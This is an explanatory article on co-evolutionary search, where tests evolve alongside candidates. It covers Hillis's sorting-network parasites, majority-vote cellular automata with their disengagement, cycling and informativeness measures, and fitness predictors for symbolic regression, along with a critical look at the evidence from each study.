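Evolving the tests only helps if altered copies of a good test tend to be good too. The network without (2,3) fails to sort the input 1010. If we swap the values on two lines of that input, the network still fails for four of the six possible swaps, compared with only a quarter of random inputs. But flipping any single digit of 1010 gives an input that the network sorts, so the way a search alters its tests matters.

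### Networks and parasites on one grid

The smallest known network for 16 lines in 1990 had 60 comparators. M. W. Green designed it by hand in 1969, after others had reduced the number from 65 to 63 and then 62.

Hillis stored each candidate as 15 pairs of chromosomes, imitating animals and plants that inherit one copy from each parent. Each chromosome was a string of 32 bits that encoded four comparators, so the 15 pairs had 60 positions with two entries each. The network included both entries at a position if they differed, but only one if they matched. It could therefore have between 60 and 120 comparators, with fewer as the two copies became more alike. Hillis wanted evolution to be able to pass through longer networks on the way to shorter ones, because shortening a network that works may be easier than repairing a short one that doesn't.

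Two of his choices affect how we should interpret the result. He set the minimum at 60 comparators to match Green's network, so the search could equal the record but could beat it only if some comparators turned out to be redundant. He also started every candidate with the same 32 comparators, an opening shared by most of the best networks then known, so more than half of a record-sized network was in place before the search began.

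The population had 65,536 networks, as many as there were processors in his computer, a Connection Machine. They sat on a square grid with opposite edges joined. In the version without parasites, each generation went as follows:

1. The program scored each network by the share of test cases that it sorted. A random sample could stand in for the full set of inputs.
2. It discarded the worse half of the population.
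3. It cut each surviving chromosome pair at a random point and joined the front of one copy to the back of the other. It also mutated about one site in a thousand.
4. It paired networks with near neighbors on the grid and put their offspring in the parents' places.

Typically, one good design or a few equally good ones appeared early and spread until they filled the grid. Where two designs met, their offspring didn't work, and progress usually stopped once these borders had formed. The best network from these runs had 65 comparators, no better than the hand-made design of 1962.

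Hillis then added a second population to the same grid, whose members he called parasites. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 test cases. The program ran each network on the parasite at its grid location. The network's score rose with each test it passed, while the parasite scored one point for each test the network failed. The parasites then went through selection, crossover and mutation of their own.

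Pairing by location suits a population in which different areas hold different designs. A test's value depends on which faults are nearby, as with the two damaged four-line networks. Parasites in one area can specialize in the faults found there.

He reported that the runs with parasites gave "consistently better and faster results". Their best network had 61 comparators, four fewer than the best without parasites and one more than Green's.

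Dobbelaere's *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* still lists Green's figure of 60 as the smallest known size for 16 inputs. Nobody has proved that it is the minimum. The proven lower bound is 57, and exact minimums are known only for up to 12 inputs. Recent attempts have also failed to beat other records in the table. In October 2026, an AI agent described in Ganesan's *Infinity Machine* (2026) chose the 31-input problem itself and tied the record of 180.

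### Local optima, wasted tests and overfitting

Hillis gave two reasons for evolving the tests, neither of which was to prevent overfitting. The first was to escape local optima, which are designs that no small change can improve. As soon as an imperfect design becomes common, tests that expose its faults score well and multiply, and the design loses its advantage. He reported that searches with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while searches with evolving tests had not got stuck after tens of thousands.

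His other reason was to waste fewer tests. After the first few generations, almost every viable network passed most of the tests, so the results hardly affected which networks survived. It takes far fewer tests to distinguish a faulty network from a perfect one with parasites that have evolved to hit the remaining faults than with random sampling.

*A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) lists overfitting, along with local optima, among the problems Hillis ran into before he added parasites. This is a later interpretation, but it is plausible because parasites are rewarded for exposing faults that a fixed set of tests would keep missing.

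Overfitting and getting stuck at a local optimum are different problems. If every network were scored on all 65,536 binary inputs, its score would equal its true performance, so overfitting would be impossible. The population could still get stuck on a network that sorts 99% of inputs and that no single change improves. Parasites could dislodge the population, but only by pushing that network's score well below 99%. That would make the score less accurate, whereas a cure for overfitting should make it more accurate.

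In the four-line example, the network without (2,3) sorts three quarters of all inputs, but it would score zero against a parasite made entirely of inputs like 1010. The network without (1,2), which is also faulty, would get a perfect score against the same parasite.

Parasites also get no reward for continuing to test for old faults, and Hillis mentions no archive of past tests. He described "successive waves of epidemic and immunity" and considered the constant change a benefit, but some of those waves may have been cycles in which networks lost the same comparators again.

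### How much the 1990 result proves

The sizes are not in doubt. The paper prints the 61-comparator network, and anyone can check it on all 65,536 inputs. It is much less certain what caused the improvement from 65 to 61 comparators.

Hillis reported the best network from each method but not the number of runs, the average result or the spread. A method that gets more attempts will tend to produce a better best result, even when every result is measured exactly. The two methods also did not have equal budgets, since Hillis stopped the runs without parasites after at most 5,000 generations, when progress had usually ceased, while some runs with parasites lasted tens of thousands.

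The baseline is also a poor stand-in for a fixed test set. He wrote that a random sample of tests could approximate the full score, but didn't say how large his samples were or how often he replaced them. If he drew new tests every generation, the networks had no fixed set to overfit. The comparison would still be useful, but it would be between evolved tests and random ones rather than between evolved tests and a fixed set.

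He had also tried two intermediate methods, in which the tests changed over time or varied across the grid but did not evolve. He described only the evolving version because it gave the most interesting results. Results for the other two would have shown how much of the gain came from changing the tests at all and how much from selecting them for the failures they caused.

A fixed set of tests could also have served as an exact baseline, because the 32 starting comparators remove most of the possible patterns. In Green's network, these comparators form four rounds. If the lines are numbered from 0 to 15 in binary, each round compares the lines whose numbers differ in one particular digit. After these rounds, changing any digit of a line's number from 0 to 1 gives the number of a line whose value is at least as high. Only 168 patterns of zeros and ones have this property, and 17 of them are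 already sorted. As long as the opening stays intact, the other 151 are enough to test the rest of the network completely, which is roughly ten times as many tests as one parasite held.

An experiment could test whether local optima or poor testing was the main problem by giving four groups of searches the same total number of test runs. One group would use a fixed sample of tests, one a new random sample each generation, one parasites, and one all 151 patterns. If the searches using all 151 patterns did as badly as those using the fixed sample, the main problem would be local optima. If they did as well as those using parasites, the main problem would be poor testing, and the results from the new random samples would show whether the tests had to evolve or only to change.

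### Later searches for small networks

Later searches reached 60 without parasites. Hugues Juillé's evolutionary search built networks step by step and found a 60-comparator network for 16 inputs, without starting from the 32 fixed comparators. *Evolving Minimal-Size Sorting Networks* (Valsalam and Miikkulainen, 2011) also matched 60. Its method adds comparators in an order that builds up the network's symmetry, and uses evolution to improve those choices. It set new records for 17, 18, 19, 20 and 22 inputs, including 71 comparators instead of 73 for 17 inputs, though for 15 inputs its best network used one comparator more than the record. The 65 that Hillis got without parasites was therefore a limit of his particular search, and a better way of building networks improved on it at least as much as better tests did.

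Some evidence supports his point about computing time. In a student paper, *Coevolution of Sorting Networks and Training Vectors*, Žaloudek evolved a reduced set of test inputs alongside the networks and reported shorter running times, better results or both.

The best-documented later experiment is in *Phylogeny-Informed Interaction Estimation Accelerates Co-Evolutionary Learning* (2024), by Garbus, Willkens and colleagues. They evolved 16-input networks against parasites, with 30 runs for each condition. Each parasite was a single list of 16 numbers, mutated by swapping two of them. A network that sorted every parasite received a bonus, which was larger for smaller networks over the range from 120 comparators down to 60.

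The experiment tested how many of the pairings between networks and parasites a search has to run. One condition ran all of them. The other two ran about a third and estimated the remaining results from those of close relatives. In one of these, the program tested every new network against all the parasites kept as parents, and every new parasite against all the parent networks. In the other, it divided both populations into random groups and ran each group of networks against one group of parasites.

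Running every pairing and pairing with parents both produced networks of just over 70 comparators, while networks evolved with random groups stayed above 90. Garbus and colleagues trace much of the difference to early estimation errors, which were larger with random groups and made the search more likely to select networks that didn't sort every input. Rewarding short networks favors removing comparators, so the search needs accurate results to distinguish redundant comparators from necessary ones. The four-line network without (2,3) is a small example of this problem.

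This study has no condition with a fixed test set, so it can't show whether evolving the tests was better than keeping them fixed. It does suggest that parasites account for only part of the 61-comparator result from 1990, because its networks were about ten comparators larger even with all pairings run. Garbus and colleagues used a population of about 600 networks instead of the 65,536 used in 1990, bred each network from a single parent, and don't describe a head start of 32 comparators.

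In *Learning lessons from the common cold*, Cartlidge and Bullock tried to prevent disengagement by no longer giving the highest score to parasites that beat every network. Their results suggest that this can help with sorting networks too.

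## Majority-vote cellular automata: when harder tests stop helping

Hillis's parasites earned a point for every failure they caused, which assumes that harder tests are better. That assumption fails in a small problem long used to study co-evolution, where a ring of simple cells has to take a majority vote. The tests become extremely hard as the vote approaches a tie, and results on the hardest ones do little to show which candidates are better.

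### The majority task

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update together at each step under one fixed rule. In the standard majority task, also known as density classification, 149 cells form a ring and each holds a 0 or a 1. The rule sets a cell's next state from its present state and those of its three neighbors on each side. These seven cells can form $2^7=128$ patterns, so a rule is a table of 128 zeros and ones. Each table is a candidate, and each starting row is a test case. A rule passes if, after 320 steps, every cell holds the value that was in the majority at the start.

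The task is difficult because no cell has access to the whole row. The obvious rule sets each cell to the majority value in its seven-cell neighbourhood, but this fails, as Reasonable Deviations' *Evolving cellular automata to solve problems, part 2* (2018) describes. A block of four or more equal cells never changes, because at least four of the seven cells in each member's neighbourhood are in the block. About 99% of random rows contain such a block of 0s and another of 1s, so they never become uniform. Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no two-state rule is right for every row of every length, so the aim is a high pass rate.

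Pagie and Mitchell, in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, describe three strategies that searches find, usually in this order:

| Strategy | What the rule does | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Turns every row into all 0s, or every row into all 1s | About 50% |
| Block-expanding | Settles on one value unless the row contains a long block of the other (typically seven cells or more), which then spreads | 55–72% |
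| Particle | Uses moving patterns that carry information along the row and interact when they meet | 72% or more |

These pass rates were measured on rows made by tossing a fair coin for each cell, which is the usual way to measure true performance on this task. Such a row has 74.5 ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, so most of the votes are close. Many searches find a block-expanding rule and then stop improving.

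### Disengagement and cycling

A row with 75 ones and a row with 74 can differ in a single cell, yet they have to end in opposite states. Rules therefore become less reliable as the density (the share of ones) approaches one half. If a row's score is the number of rules that fail on it, near-even rows score highest and are copied most. Mutation also tends to move rows toward an even split, because there are far more near-even rows than lopsided ones.

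Whether a weak rule passes a near-even row depends mostly on how the row's cells happen to be arranged. Selection then favors the rows whose arrangements defeat every rule in the current population. Once such rows take over, every rule scores zero and every row gets the maximum score, so selection has no differences to act on in either population. This is called disengagement, and it also happens when the tests are so easy that every candidate passes. Mutation continues during disengagement and gradually destroys what earlier selection built up.

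Cycling is a different failure, in which the populations keep changing but return to old strategies. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. If most candidates play rock, opponents that play paper multiply. This favors candidates that play scissors, then opponents that play rock, then candidates that play paper, and so on back to the start. Each change raises one population's score without making its members better players. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) gives a natural example from side-blotched lizards, whose males have three mating strategies, each of which beats one of the others and loses to the third. Biologists saw the numbers of each type rise and fall over six years.

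On the majority task, the cycle involves default rules, which give every row the same answer. If most rules turn every row into 0s, they fail on rows with mostly 1s, so those rows multiply. Rules that turn every row into 1s then pass every test and take over, until rows with mostly 0s return. Pagie and Mitchell report that co-evolution on this task generally produces such oscillations.

Some rules for the majority task handle both kinds of row, whereas rock-paper-scissors has no best move. The population cycles because it loses an ability as soon as nothing tests it. *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning* (Williams, 2004) describes the same pattern with two problems, A and B. Candidates learn to solve B, forget how to solve A, and then face A again.

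*Coevolving Cellular Automata* (Paredis, 1997) describes these oscillations and proposes a simple change that greatly improved performance. According to Pagie and Mitchell, the change replaced the evolving rows with random ones, which stopped the oscillations by removing co-evolution.

### Limiting how hard the tests become

Juillé and Pollack (1998), in *Coevolutionary Learning*, kept the tests evolving and reported a very significant improvement on the best known results. Their search restricted which rows could be selected, so that the rows could not get much harder than the current rules could handle. A rule from this line of work classified 86% of coin-toss rows correctly, the highest figure Pagie and Mitchell knew of. Ferreira (2002), in *Discovery of the Boolean Functions to the Best Density-Classification Rules*, also credits co-evolution with the two best rules then known. Wolz and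 de Oliveira, in *Very Effective Evolutionary Techniques for Searching Cellular Automata Rule Spaces*, later found a few thousand better rules by combining several evolutionary techniques.

Juillé and Pollack also changed how the search scored the rules, using a method called resource sharing. Each test has one point to give, and the candidates that pass it divide the point equally:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{t}\frac{r(c,t)}{\sum_{c'} r(c',t)},$$

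where tests that nobody passes contribute nothing. A test that 50 candidates pass is worth 0.02 to each of them, while a test that only two pass is worth 0.5. A rule with a rare ability can therefore survive even if its average is mediocre.

*Resource sharing and coevolution in evolving cellular automata* (Werfel, Mitchell and Crutchfield, 2000) found that much of the improvement came from resource sharing rather than co-evolution, and that sharing works at least partly by preserving diversity among the rules. Computing power is another factor, since some of the most successful searches, including one by Juillé and Pollack, used far more than most other studies. A search with evolving tests reached the 86% rule, but that result doesn't show how much the tests contributed.

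### Evolving whole rows, or only their densities

Pagie and Mitchell made a cleaner comparison. They placed 900 rules and 900 starting rows on a 30-by-30 grid with opposite edges joined, so that each site held one rule and one row. A rule's score came from the nine rows at its own site and the eight sites around it, while a row's score came only from the rule at its own site. In every generation, each rule competed with its eight neighbors for its place, and better-ranked rules were more likely to win. Mutation then altered the winners. Each run lasted 5,000 generations and tested rules on rows about 40 million times.

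A row $x$ with density $d(x)$ earned

$$\Phi(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the rule passes,}\\[2pt] \left|d(x)-\tfrac12\right| & \text{if the rule fails.}\end{cases}$$

The formula gives a row a higher score for defeating a rule when the row is easier to classify. A row of all 1s scores 0.5 for defeating a rule, 149 times as much as a row with 75 ones. Near-even rows therefore lose their advantage as long as more lopsided rows can still defeat the rules.

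In the control, each generation received new random rows, with every density equally likely. A third version evolved only the density of each row and filled in a new random pattern every generation. Pagie and Mitchell ran each version 100 times.

| Source of the rows | Runs that found a particle rule | Average pass rate of the best particle rule |
|---|---|---|
| New random rows | 2 | Not reported |
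| Evolved densities, random patterns | 23 | 80% |
| Evolved rows | 86 | 76% |

They trace the high success rate to "deceptive blocks". A block-expanding rule treats a long block of 1s as a sign that 1s are in the majority. Rows evolved that had a long block of 1s but a majority of 0s, or the reverse. Block-expanding rules got these rows wrong, so the rules that survived were the ones that didn't rely on blocks. Deceptive blocks are much rarer in random rows, and the version with evolved densities couldn't preserve them because it drew a new pattern each time.

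In one run, Pagie and Mitchell also compared the rules' results on evolved rows with their results on random rows of the same densities. After block-expanding rules appeared, the rules did worse on the evolved rows for the rest of the run. Five particle rules from the last generation did better on rows from the block-expanding period than on random rows. Pagie and Mitchell infer that these rules used the deceptive blocks as clues to the true majority. The same five rules did worse on rows from the particle period than on random rows, by an even larger margin than the rules of that time. Those rows exposed weaknesses that particle rules still had at the end of the run.

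The last column of the table suggests that this pressure has a drawback. Pagie and Mitchell think that rules selected on unusual patterns become less general. A search can thus create its own distribution shift, because the rules adapt to evolved rows that no longer resemble coin-toss rows.

However, the averages include only successful runs, 23 in one case and 86 in the other. If the pass rates are roughly normally distributed with the reported standard deviation of 4 points, the best 23 of the 86 runs would average about 81%. Evolving whole rows may simply have added many moderately good runs that would otherwise have failed. Someone who runs 100 searches and keeps the best rule might do no worse by evolving whole rows.

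The control was also handicapped because it selected rules mainly on easy rows and then measured them on hard ones. When every density is equally likely, 80% of rows have a majority of more than 60%, compared with under 2% of coin-toss rows. Letting the densities evolve could correct this, and in one run they clustered around 0.48 and 0.55. Some of the rise from 2 successful runs to 23 may come from this correction, and a control with coin-toss rows would have shown how much. The rise from 23 to 86 is better evidence for co-evolution, because both versions could adjust the density but only one could evolve patterns.

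All three versions used the grid, so comparing them can't show what the spatial layout contributed. Pagie and Hogeweg had tested this earlier by running co-evolution on a grid with and without continually shuffling the populations. The search cycled with shuffling and evolved good rules without it. In a shuffled population, one type can quickly replace all the others. With local breeding, as on Hillis's grid, different types can coexist, and a rule on the border between two areas may face both kinds of row. But a grid isn't sufficient, since the control also used one and failed in 98 runs.

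The setups ranked the same by diversity as by success rate. In single runs, the population tested on evolved rows kept default and block-expanding rules alongside particle rules. In the control, the first clearly better rule took over the whole population, and diversity never recovered. Pagie and Mitchell leave open whether diversity caused the success or was a side effect. The resource-sharing result makes a causal role more plausible, because sharing preserves diversity without evolving any tests.

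The effect also occurs in another task. Williams evolved formulas to match a target function on 676 points. Of the co-evolutionary runs, 78% succeeded, while no run of the standard method did.

### Rewarding tests for partial wins

The $\Phi$ formula works only because researchers know in advance that near-even rows are hard. Reduced virulence, which Cartlidge and Bullock tried on sorting networks, does not need this knowledge because it scores tests using only the results of contests. They took the idea from diseases that spread better when the host stays active. In their original version, a test scores highest when the candidates win 25% of their contests against it, and lower when they win more or less often.

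Cartlidge later gave a general formula. Let $x$ be the number of candidates that a test defeats, divided by the number that the most successful current test defeats. The reward is

$$F(x,\lambda)=\frac{2x}{\lambda}-\frac{x^2}{\lambda^2}=1-\left(1-\frac{x}{\lambda}\right)^2,\qquad \tfrac12\le\lambda\le 1.$$

It peaks at $x=\lambda$, so $\lambda$ sets how many victories are ideal.

| Victories relative to the best test, $x$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=0.75$ | $\lambda=0.5$ |
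|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

With $\lambda=1$, a test always scores higher for defeating more opponents, as in ordinary co-evolution, but with $\lambda=0.75$, a test that defeats every opponent scores no higher than one that defeats half of them.

Cartlidge and Bullock first tried reduced virulence on a game in which each player is a string of 100 bits and the player with more 1s wins. They gave the tests an advantage by letting each one carry two strings and count a position if either string had a 1 there. Mutation alone would take candidates to a score of about 50 and tests to about 75. Under the ordinary reward, both populations improved quickly, disengaged at around generation 75 and drifted back to those levels until about generation 450. Under reduced virulence, they stayed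 engaged. When each test carried three strings, the populations disengaged immediately and permanently under the ordinary reward, but stayed engaged in every run with reduced virulence. Cartlidge and Bullock hand-picked the runs they plotted, but described them as representative.

Cartlidge then measured how much rewarding partial wins reduces performance when there is no disengagement to prevent. To guarantee engagement, he drew each player's opponents from its own population. Over 30 runs, the average share of 1s fell from 99.1% with $\lambda=1$ to 94.8% with $\lambda=0.75$ and 75.1% with $\lambda=0.5$.

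He also tried new random tests in every generation, which kept candidates at about 60% ones. Co-evolution did roughly 30 points better than random tests when it was engaged, but fell to 50% when it disengaged. Co-evolved tests can therefore do worse than random ones, even on a problem that suits co-evolution.

Reduced virulence can't restart a search that has already disengaged. If every test defeats every candidate, every test has $x=1$ and earns the same reward, whatever the value of $\lambda$. In 30 runs that Cartlidge started in this state, the populations took the same time to re-engage under all three settings. The formula also does little when tests are too easy. Because $x$ is relative to the best current test, the most successful test can lose reward even if it defeats only a few candidates.

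Cartlidge and Bullock also used sorting networks with 13 inputs and exactly 45 comparators, the smallest number then known to work. They measured the share of all inputs that the best network sorted, averaged over 30 runs. Reduced virulence clearly helped with populations of 25, but the benefit shrank at 50 and 100. This fits their explanation, since in a small population it is more likely that every test beats every network. They call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

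### Informativeness

Setting $\lambda=0.5$ can also be interpreted as rewarding a test in proportion to the number of candidate pairs it separates, when the best current test defeats every candidate. A test separates a pair if one candidate passes and the other fails, so a test that $k$ of $n$ candidates pass separates $k(n-k)$ pairs. If $x$ is the share of candidates that the test defeats, this number is $n^2x(1-x)$, and the reduced-virulence reward is $4x(1-x)$.

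Informativeness is how well a test separates candidates from one another. A common measure is the number of distinctions the test makes. A test makes a distinction for the ordered pair $(a,b)$ if $a$ does better on it than $b$. The first three tests in this table are an example from de Jong and Pollack's *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*, and the fourth is an addition that every candidate fails.

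| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Candidate B | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Candidate C | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Candidates defeated | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Distinctions made | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Test 4 is the hardest and the least informative. A search that rewarded difficulty would fill its test population with copies of Test 4 and disengage.

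Counting the distinctions each test makes isn't enough to choose which set of tests to keep, because two tests with equal counts may separate the same pairs of candidates. Averaging results also loses information because, as Liskowski and Krawiec point out, it ignores that candidates often have to master unrelated skills. For example, two candidates that each pass one test get the same average even if they pass different tests.

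Comparing candidates by dominance preserves such differences. Candidate $a$ dominates candidate $b$ if $a$ does at least as well as $b$ on every test and better on at least one. In the table, C dominates A, and neither B nor C dominates the other.

Checking dominance seems to require every possible test. De Jong and Pollack showed that it doesn't, in work that they published in full as *Ideal evaluation from coevolution* (2004). For each ordered pair $(a,b)$, keep one test that $a$ passes and $b$ fails, if there is one. With $n$ candidates there are $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, so this keeps at most $n(n-1)$ tests. (They state the bound as $n^2$, but no candidate needs separating from itself.)

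The proof is short. With pass/fail results, $a$ dominates $b$ when two things are true:

1. Some test exists that $a$ passes and $b$ fails.
2. No test exists that $b$ passes and $a$ fails.

The kept set contains a test of either kind exactly when the full set does, so both statements hold on the kept tests if and only if they hold on all tests. Every dominance relation among the $n$ candidates therefore stays the same. The argument also works for numerical results, with "does better than" in place of "passes and fails".

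For 100 rules on the majority task, 9,900 of the roughly $7\times10^{44}$ possible starting rows are enough. In the example, tests 1, 2 and 3 separate every pair that any test can separate, so test 4 is unnecessary.

One test often covers many pairs, so the number of tests needed is usually smaller than the bound. De Jong's *The challenge of accurate evaluation* describes a tiny version of the game Nim with nine distinct opponents, in which the results against five of them determine the results against all nine. But in some collections, the number of necessary tests grows with the square of $n$. For example, we can split the candidates into two equal halves and, for every $a$ in one half and $b$ in the other, create a test that $a$ alone passes in its half and $b$ alone fails in its half. No other test in this collection has $a$ passing and $b$ failing, so all $n^2/4$ tests are necessary.

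The kept set doesn't preserve average scores. Suppose that $a$ passes only one of 100 tests and $b$ passes the other 99. The rule keeps one test that only $a$ passes and one that only $b$ passes, so the two candidates have equal average scores on the kept set. The kept set still shows correctly that neither candidate dominates the other, but dominance doesn't measure expected performance, which is what a user of the majority rule wants.

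The set also doesn't preserve relations involving candidates that don't exist yet. A test that every current candidate fails doesn't distinguish between them, so the rule discards it. If a later candidate is the first to pass that test, the remaining tests may not show its improvement, so a search has to keep looking for tests as its candidates change.

The theorem proves that a small set of tests exists but doesn't show how to find it. De Jong and Pollack's algorithm, DELPHI, evolves tests to make distinctions. A new test replaces its parent only if it makes every distinction the parent makes and at least one more. A new candidate must dominate an existing one on the current tests to replace it.

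The algorithm was tried on an artificial game in which each player is a list of five numbers. A test and a candidate are compared only on the test's highest number, so a population of tests can easily neglect some of the five. The game was also hard because 86% of the mutations that raised one number lowered another, usually by more. Averaged over 100 runs, the candidates' lowest number kept rising only with methods that made each test compete with its own offspring. When any sufficiently good test could replace any other, the candidates neglected some numbers and got worse. This supports keeping a varied set of tests, but the game is artificial and its five skills are separate by design.

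### Measuring accuracy on nine cells

*A comparison of evaluation methods in coevolution* tests these ideas on a majority task with nine cells, where each cell's next state depends on five cells. There are only $2^9=512$ starting rows, so every rule can be scored on all of them and its true performance is known exactly.

The study's main measure is the objective fitness correlation, the correlation across the candidates in one generation between measured score $\hat f$ and true performance $f$:

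$$\text{OFC}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(\hat f,f)}{\sigma_{\hat f}\,\sigma_f}.$$

A correlation of 1 means that the measured scores rank the candidates correctly, with the right relative spacing. The correlation does not depend on the overall level of the scores, so if hard tests lower every score by 30 points, it is still 1 and selection is unaffected. This makes it a better measure for evolving tests than the gap between $\hat f$ and $f$, which is the natural measure of overfitting on a fixed set.

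The study evolved 100 rules against 64 rows for 200 generations, with ten runs for each of four scoring methods:

- **Average score.** A rule earns its share of tests passed, and a row earns its share of rules defeated.
- **Weighted score.** Passing a test counts for more if few rules pass it. The text says that defeating a strong rule also earns a row more, but the printed formula gives more for defeating a weak one.
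- **Average informativeness.** The score is 70% average score and 30% number of distinctions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- **Weighted informativeness.** This uses the same 70:30 mixture, but each distinction counts for less if many tests make it.

Rules receive credit for distinctions as well, for separating easy rows from hard ones.

Both informativeness methods still reward mainly difficulty. Under average informativeness, a row that defeats a share $x$ of the rules scores $0.7x+0.3\cdot4x(1-x)$, provided that some row splits the rules evenly and another separates none. This score peaks at $x\approx0.79$, close to the 75% that Cartlidge and Bullock chose. But the peak is shallow, since a row that defeats every rule still scores 0.70, compared with 0.75 for the best row.

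Weighted informativeness did best on correlation and on the true performance of the best rule. Average score had the lowest correlation. The correlation started high for all four methods, because the first rows were a random sample, and fell as the rows evolved. In single runs it was sometimes negative, so rules with higher scores tended to be worse.

The study also ran a search that scored every rule on all 512 rows. For the same number of test runs, all four co-evolutionary methods produced better rules than this search, particularly early on. They used an eighth as many test runs per generation. When the methods were compared over the same number of generations, only weighted informativeness did as well as full testing.

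The reported significance levels, some below $10^{-60}$, overstate the evidence. The statistical tests treat generations as independent observations, but each generation resembles the one before, and there were only ten runs per method. The methods ranked similarly with seven and eleven cells. On a different task, deciding whether a row of six bits has an odd number of 1s, weighted informativeness was still the best of the four, but full testing beat them all and the correlation showed no clear pattern.

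Symmetry also makes the nine-cell task easier to test than its 512 possible starting rows suggest. On a ring, rotating the starting row rotates everything that follows, so a rule passes either all rotations of a row or none. The 512 rows fall into 60 groups, with every row in a group giving the same result, and the test population had 64 places. Weighted informativeness rewards duplicates less, so it may have done well by collecting one row from nearly every group. With 149 cells, no population could come close to that. The study also had no condition with 64 fixed rows or 64 new random ones, so its results can be used to rank ways of rewarding evolving tests but can't show that evolving them was better than sampling.

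## Symbolic regression: test subsets selected for predicting the full score

In some searches, there are already enough good tests, but running them all would take too much computation. This is common in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. Ordinary regression starts with a formula of known shape, such as $y=ax+b$, and adjusts the numbers in it. Symbolic regression also varies the shape by combining operations such as addition, division, sine and logarithm. Given the points (1, 2), (2, 5) and (3, 10), it might find $y=x^2+1$.

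Each formula is a candidate and each data point is a test case. A formula passes a point if its output is within a set tolerance of the recorded value, and its score is the share of points it passes. Many searches instead use the average size of the error. A formula can easily overfit. For example, adding $(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$ to $x^2+1$ doesn't change the output at the three points $x=1$, $2$ and $3$, but raises it from 101 to 605 at $x=10$.

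A run may score millions of formulas on hundreds or thousands of points each. One way to reduce this computation is to score formulas on a small subset of the points, and to evolve the subset so that formulas' scores on it stay close to their scores on all the points.

### Formulas, predictors and trainers

Schmidt and Lipson (2008) developed this method in *Coevolution of Fitness Predictors*. Their search has populations of 128 formulas, 8 fitness predictors and 10 trainers. A fitness predictor, usually a small subset of the data, estimates a formula's full score with less computation. Trainers are formulas whose full scores the search has already computed. The search uses the trainers to choose the best predictor, then scores the formulas with it.

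Earlier methods often estimated scores with a model, such as a neural network. Researchers had to train the model and decide how accurate it needed to be. A co-evolved predictor has to be accurate only for the formulas in the current population, and it can change as they change. Schmidt and Lipson later used the method in Eureqa, a program that looks for simple equations in data.

Šikulová and Sekanina (2012), in *Coevolution in Cartesian Genetic Programming*, describe their own version in detail. They had 200 data points, and each predictor was a list of 12 of them. The search works as follows:

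1. **Score the formulas.** In each generation, the search makes 12 altered copies of the current best formula and scores them on the 12 points in the best predictor. A copy that does at least as well as its parent replaces it.
2. **Check apparent solutions.** If a formula's predicted score reaches the target, the search computes its full score on all 200 points. It stops if the full score also reaches the target, and otherwise asks for a new predictor.
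3. **Update the trainers.** There are eight trainers. Some are recent best formulas, and the rest are random formulas that add variety. The search computes each new trainer's full score once, and the new trainer replaces an old one.
4. **Evolve the predictors.** Once every 100 generations of formulas, the search grades 32 predictors on the trainers and breeds from the better ones. It also replaces the worst predictor with a random one. The best predictor then takes over the scoring in step 1.

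Step 2 is necessary because flawed formulas often pass small subsets. A formula that fails on 20 of the 200 points has about a 27% chance of passing all 12 points in a random subset.

Steps 3 and 4 stop formulas from exploiting a particular subset for long. Suppose a formula passes all 12 points in the current predictor but only 60% of the full data. Once the formula becomes a trainer, the predictor has an error of 0.4 on it, and subsets that include some of the points the formula fails have lower errors. The formula then loses its high score.

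The predictors have to change slowly, though. In *Adaptive Fitness Predictors in Coevolutionary Cartesian Genetic Programming*, a later study by Drahosova, Sekanina and Wiglasz from the same group, updating the predictors every generation changed the scoring too fast for the search to find good formulas in a reasonable time.

A good fitness predictor needs easy and hard points in roughly the right proportions. Hillis rewarded his parasites for containing inputs that the sorting networks failed, but a predictor made entirely of hard points might give a score of zero to a formula that passes 90% of the data. Drahosova and colleagues plotted which points their predictors used. On two of five functions, the predictors used more points at peaks and valleys, and on the other three the points were spread across the whole range.

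### Accurate scores and correct rankings

Let $F(c)$ be the share of all training points that formula $c$ passes, and let $P_S(c)$ be the share that it passes in subset $S$. The predictor's error is the average difference between the two over the $u$ trainers $t_1,\dots,t_u$:

$$E(S)=\frac{1}{u}\sum_{j=1}^{u}\big|F(t_j)-P_S(t_j)\big|.$$

The table shows three predictors graded on three trainers.

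| | Trainer 1 | Trainer 2 | Trainer 3 | Mean error | Order of the trainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | | |
| Predictor A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.067 | Correct |
| Predictor B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.267 | Correct |
| Predictor C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.200 | Trainers 2 and 3 swapped |

Predictor A is clearly the best. The error formula also ranks C above B, although C would make the search keep trainer 3 instead of the better trainer 2. B's scores are all too low, but every comparison between them comes out right, and selection depends only on comparisons. The correlation used on the nine-cell majority task would rank B above C, at 0.99 to 0.78.

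A rank predictor is graded on the order in which it ranks the trainers. This is close to the first version of the method, in *Co-evolution of Fitness Maximizers and Fitness Predictors*, where Schmidt and Lipson trained predictors to tell good solutions from bad ones. However, ranking isn't enough to decide when to stop the search. A predictor like B might give a perfect formula a score of only 0.7, so a search that checks only formulas with high predicted scores would never check it.

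The choice of trainers matters under either rule. The scores of the three trainers in the table are so far apart that most subsets would rank them correctly, so these trainers are little help in choosing between subsets. The predictors can also overfit to the trainers, just as formulas can overfit to data. There are about $6\times10^{18}$ ways to choose 12 points from 200, and many of them will closely match eight trainers' scores by chance.

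*Trainer selection strategies for coevolving rank predictors* (Ly and Lipson, 2011) compared four ways of choosing trainers on hundreds of symbolic regression problems. The best strategy added the formula with the highest rank variance, the one whose rank differed most between predictors. It reached similar rates of convergence to the other strategies with between a tenth and a quarter of the computation.

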